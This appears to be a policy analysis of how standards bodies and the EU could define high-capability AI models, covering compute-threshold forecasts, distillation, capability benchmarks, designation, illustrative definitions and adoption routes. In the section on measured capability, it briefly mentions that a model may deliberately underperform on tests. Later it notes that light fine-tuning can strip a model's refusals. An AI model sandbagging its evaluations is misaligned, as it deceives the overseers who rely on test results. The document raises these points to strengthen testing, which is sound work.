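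The number of models above a fixed training-compute threshold grows every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this number by projecting the world's total AI compute, estimating the share used to train released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes based on the 2017–2023 pattern. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

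| Line | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, total by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷, total by the end of the year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The intervals are probably too narrow. Every count for 2020–2023 fell within the range Kumar and Manning's method predicted, but they had built the model using data from those same years. Their database also includes only notable models. A separate forecast by Erben and colleagues for the 10²⁵ line ranges from 25 to 2,007 models for dates up to August 2026.

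In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold within months. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The same compute line also misses capable models. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Burden and colleagues scored 15 models on attention, comprehension, abstraction and reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3.68, almost level with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 3.73. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 4.13, ahead of GPT-4o at 3.90. None of these measures covers specialist knowledge, so the gap in a subject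 like virology could be much larger. But the results show that a compute line can separate two models with similar reasoning ability.

Extra computation at run time has a similar effect, because a model below the threshold may match one above it if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much run-time compute might be unable to use most of it. The paper raises the possibility of a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from heavy run-time use. That condition would now cover a great many models, since such training has become common.

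Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A rule that counts only the fine-tuner's own compute will therefore miss nearly every modified copy.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging position in this literature that training compute is still useful for preliminary screening but can't support a whole system of regulation. The evidence on distillation supports this view.

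### Distance from the best current model

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would rise automatically as training runs grew. It would also give regulators a steady workload, as the last row of the forecast table shows. But Erben and colleagues warn that developers couldn't easily plan around it, and that a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own training runs. Models would also drop out of the category as competitors trained larger ones.

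A committee could instead compare models with the most capable ones at a fixed date. The *International AI Safety Report* did this in January 2025, when it focused on AI at least as capable as "today's most advanced" general-purpose AI. Models that meet this standard stay covered as they get older, but more new models meet it every year.

The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model's capabilities, rather than its compute, with those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that any model among the most advanced would therefore qualify, even one with near-perfect safeguards, and argues that proof of systemic risk should also be required. That may be a fair reading of the Act, but the added requirement would work badly as a trigger for safety tests, because a developer could avoid the tests by asserting that its model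 is safe.

### Breadth of tasks

A definition based on breadth suits duties that arise because many companies build on one model, such as supplying documentation. Burden and colleagues show how to measure breadth using more than 16,000 test questions, each rated for how much it requires each of several abilities. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

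The result depends heavily on the cut-off. By average score, eight of the 15 models qualify as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5. At 4.0, Llama 3.1 405B would not be general-purpose, even though EU law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The method of averaging matters much less, because most of these models are about as good at one thing measured as at another.

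Breadth also misses specialist models, however dangerous they are.

### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do addresses the safety concern more directly than counting operations. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a test that combines scores from six public benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. They weight the scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions that explain most of the differences between models. Under their proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches that of a reference model, such as GPT-4o. Testing can stop early if a weak model does badly on one benchmark. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

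The updates matter because a reference model can become outdated. If the distilled 14-billion-parameter model can beat GPT-4o on reasoning, a threshold at GPT-4o's level no longer identifies only leading models.

Benchmarks also saturate. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and some answer keys contain errors, so the strongest models get similar scores near the top. Burden and colleagues avoid this with a difficulty scale that stays the same when testers replace the questions. They suggest tying each level to the share of people who can solve a problem. Testers would need about 100,000 volunteers for a level that one person in 100,000 can reach, so they would have to extrapolate, which makes the scale least certain for the strongest models.

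A low score may also mean that the tester used poor prompts or too few attempts, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Burden and colleagues recommend fixed settings and prompts, no human help during the test, checks for leaked questions, and reworded versions of the same questions. These conditions make a test repeatable, but a fixed procedure can still understate what a determined user could achieve with the model. A sensible compromise is to require the fixed procedure as a minimum and to count a model as having reached the level if any documented test shows that it has.

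General ability is only indirect evidence of danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks, which are still in development.

### Designation by an authority

Designation can cover a model that falls outside every general rule. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein design model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The paper cites the model's biological inputs and outputs and its leading performance in protein design.

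The argument has two weak points. It depends on ESM3 counting as general-purpose, and being the best at proteins doesn't obviously make the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading general models. A standard for biological models would be more direct.

An authority can also consider how many people use a model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives bias as an example of a risk that becomes relevant through wide use. The main problem with designation for standards writers is that SC 42 has no power to designate models, so an international standard could only refer to governments' lists, which may differ.

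| Boundary | When a developer can apply it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Models below the line match models above it in the same tests |
| Distance from the best model | At release, if the leader's figures are public | Models leave the category without becoming safer |
| Breadth of tasks | After training | A small change in the cut-off reclassifies many models |
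| Measured capability | After testing | Nearly every new model passes, or two competent testers disagree |
| Designation | After the authority decides | The list lags months behind new releases |

### What goes in the definition, the note and the requirement

According to Sun and colleagues, a good definition in regulation sets the outer boundary and leaves risk tiers to secondary documents. They cite ISO's standard on terminology work, which calls for a definition to name a broader category and the features that distinguish the concept, and to leave out features that vary, which rules out a threshold that experts revise twice a year.

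The definition should therefore name the kind of boundary, such as training compute, and refer to a value kept elsewhere. Notes should contain examples and a warning that a model in the category isn't necessarily dangerous. The separate requirements should contain the duties, the rules for counting compute and the test method.

The threshold values need to be kept somewhere that can be updated faster than an ordinary standard, which takes a ballot to change. ISO already has a maintenance agency that updates country codes without issuing a new edition of ISO 3166. A similar agency could keep a register of AI thresholds.

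### Three illustrative definitions

These definitions are illustrations, not committee proposals. They avoid the term "frontier model" because California and New York already define it differently. Two of them start from "machine learning model" because the draft entry for "AI model" may not cover a model still in training.

> **large-scale model:** machine learning model whose training compute, including that of any model whose weights it reuses, exceeds the screening value in force when its training began

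> **leading model:** foundation model whose score on the reference test, at the time of its release, is within the stated distance of the highest published score

> **high-capability model:** machine learning model that reaches the reference level in at least one listed field under the reference test conditions

Suppose the register sets the screening value at 10²⁶ and lists biological design and cyberattacks among the fields.

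| Case | Large-scale model | Leading model | High-capability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No |
| Protein-structure model | No, unless it is far larger than ESM3 | No | Possibly, if the biology test accepts protein models |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | No | Very unlikely | Probably not, but only a test can show it |
| Leading 2026 general model | Presumably yes | Yes | Probably yes |
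| Agent product | No, because it is a system; the model inside it is one | The same | The same, and the test conditions should include tools like the agent's |
| Fine-tuned copy of the leading model | Yes, because it reuses the weights | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| Open-weight release of the leading model | Yes | Yes, even after better models appear | Probably yes; the test should allow for fine-tuning by others |

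An open-weight model stays within the "leading model" definition only because of the words "at the time of its release". Without them, the model would drop out of the category as competitors improved, even though downloaded copies remained in use. The same words exclude a model that hasn't been released yet, so the definition can't support a requirement to protect models from theft before launch.

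The other two definitions work best together. A standard could require the developer of a large-scale model to test it before release, and require the developer of a high-capability model to protect its weights more strongly. The standard should also treat every large-scale model as high-capability until the tests show otherwise, so that a developer gains nothing by delaying the tests. These rules would still miss small or distilled models that are highly capable but that nobody tests. An inexpensive preliminary test for all foundation models would narrow this gap.

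The fine-tuned copy needs one more rule, because a full set of tests would be excessive for a company that only changed the model's tone. In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest either measuring changes in behaviour directly or using substitutes such as the amount of compute and data used for fine-tuning. The substitutes take less work, but a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a standard should always require a direct test of refusals.

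### Routes to adoption

| Route | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 | About three and a half years for the generative AI amendment, if it meets its catalogue date | Standards that cite the vocabulary without a year |
| Local definition in a new standard | No extra time; it appears with the standard | That standard, and any others that copy it |
| Technical specification | Usually faster than a full standard, because it skips the enquiry ballot | Any standard that cites it |
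| Reference to a legal definition | Immediate | Mainly the jurisdiction that passed the law |

A local definition is the best start for a committee that needs the term now, and it is easy to write. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), for example, defines frontier models as the "largest-scale, highest-capability subset" of foundation models and says that the term "approximately corresponds" to both the US dual-use category and the EU's models with systemic risk. That is good enough for a voluntary guidance document, but an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether a particular model is covered.

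A technical specification is a good place for the test method and the rules for counting compute, because several standards could cite it. The vocabulary amendment can come last, after committees have used the definitions and found problems with them.

Referring to a legal definition makes the most sense in Europe, where JTC 21 already has to follow the AI Act. Sun and colleagues point out that the Commission could clarify the terms "AI model" and "AI system" in updated guidelines, without amending the Act.

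### The risk of fixing a bad boundary

Defining a term early can keep a poor boundary in place for years. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, when only four models in the database used by Kumar and Manning had passed it. The Commission can change the number but had not done so by late November 2026. ISO's definition of "model" still uses wording from 2006.

The usual reply is to keep the category fixed and let the numerical threshold change. This is partly right, since the idea of regulating the most advanced models has held up better than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Waiting to set a threshold is also a problem, because each developer sets its own until there is a common one. But the EU's experience shows that the power to update a threshold doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

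A register of thresholds should therefore have a default for when the experts miss a review. The screening value could move automatically to one-tenth of the largest known training run. That rule has all the faults of a relative threshold, but it would apply only until the experts completed their review. The definitions also need a review date. Sun and colleagues argue that the committee should revise or abandon a definition when its boundary no longer matches real differences in control or responsibility.
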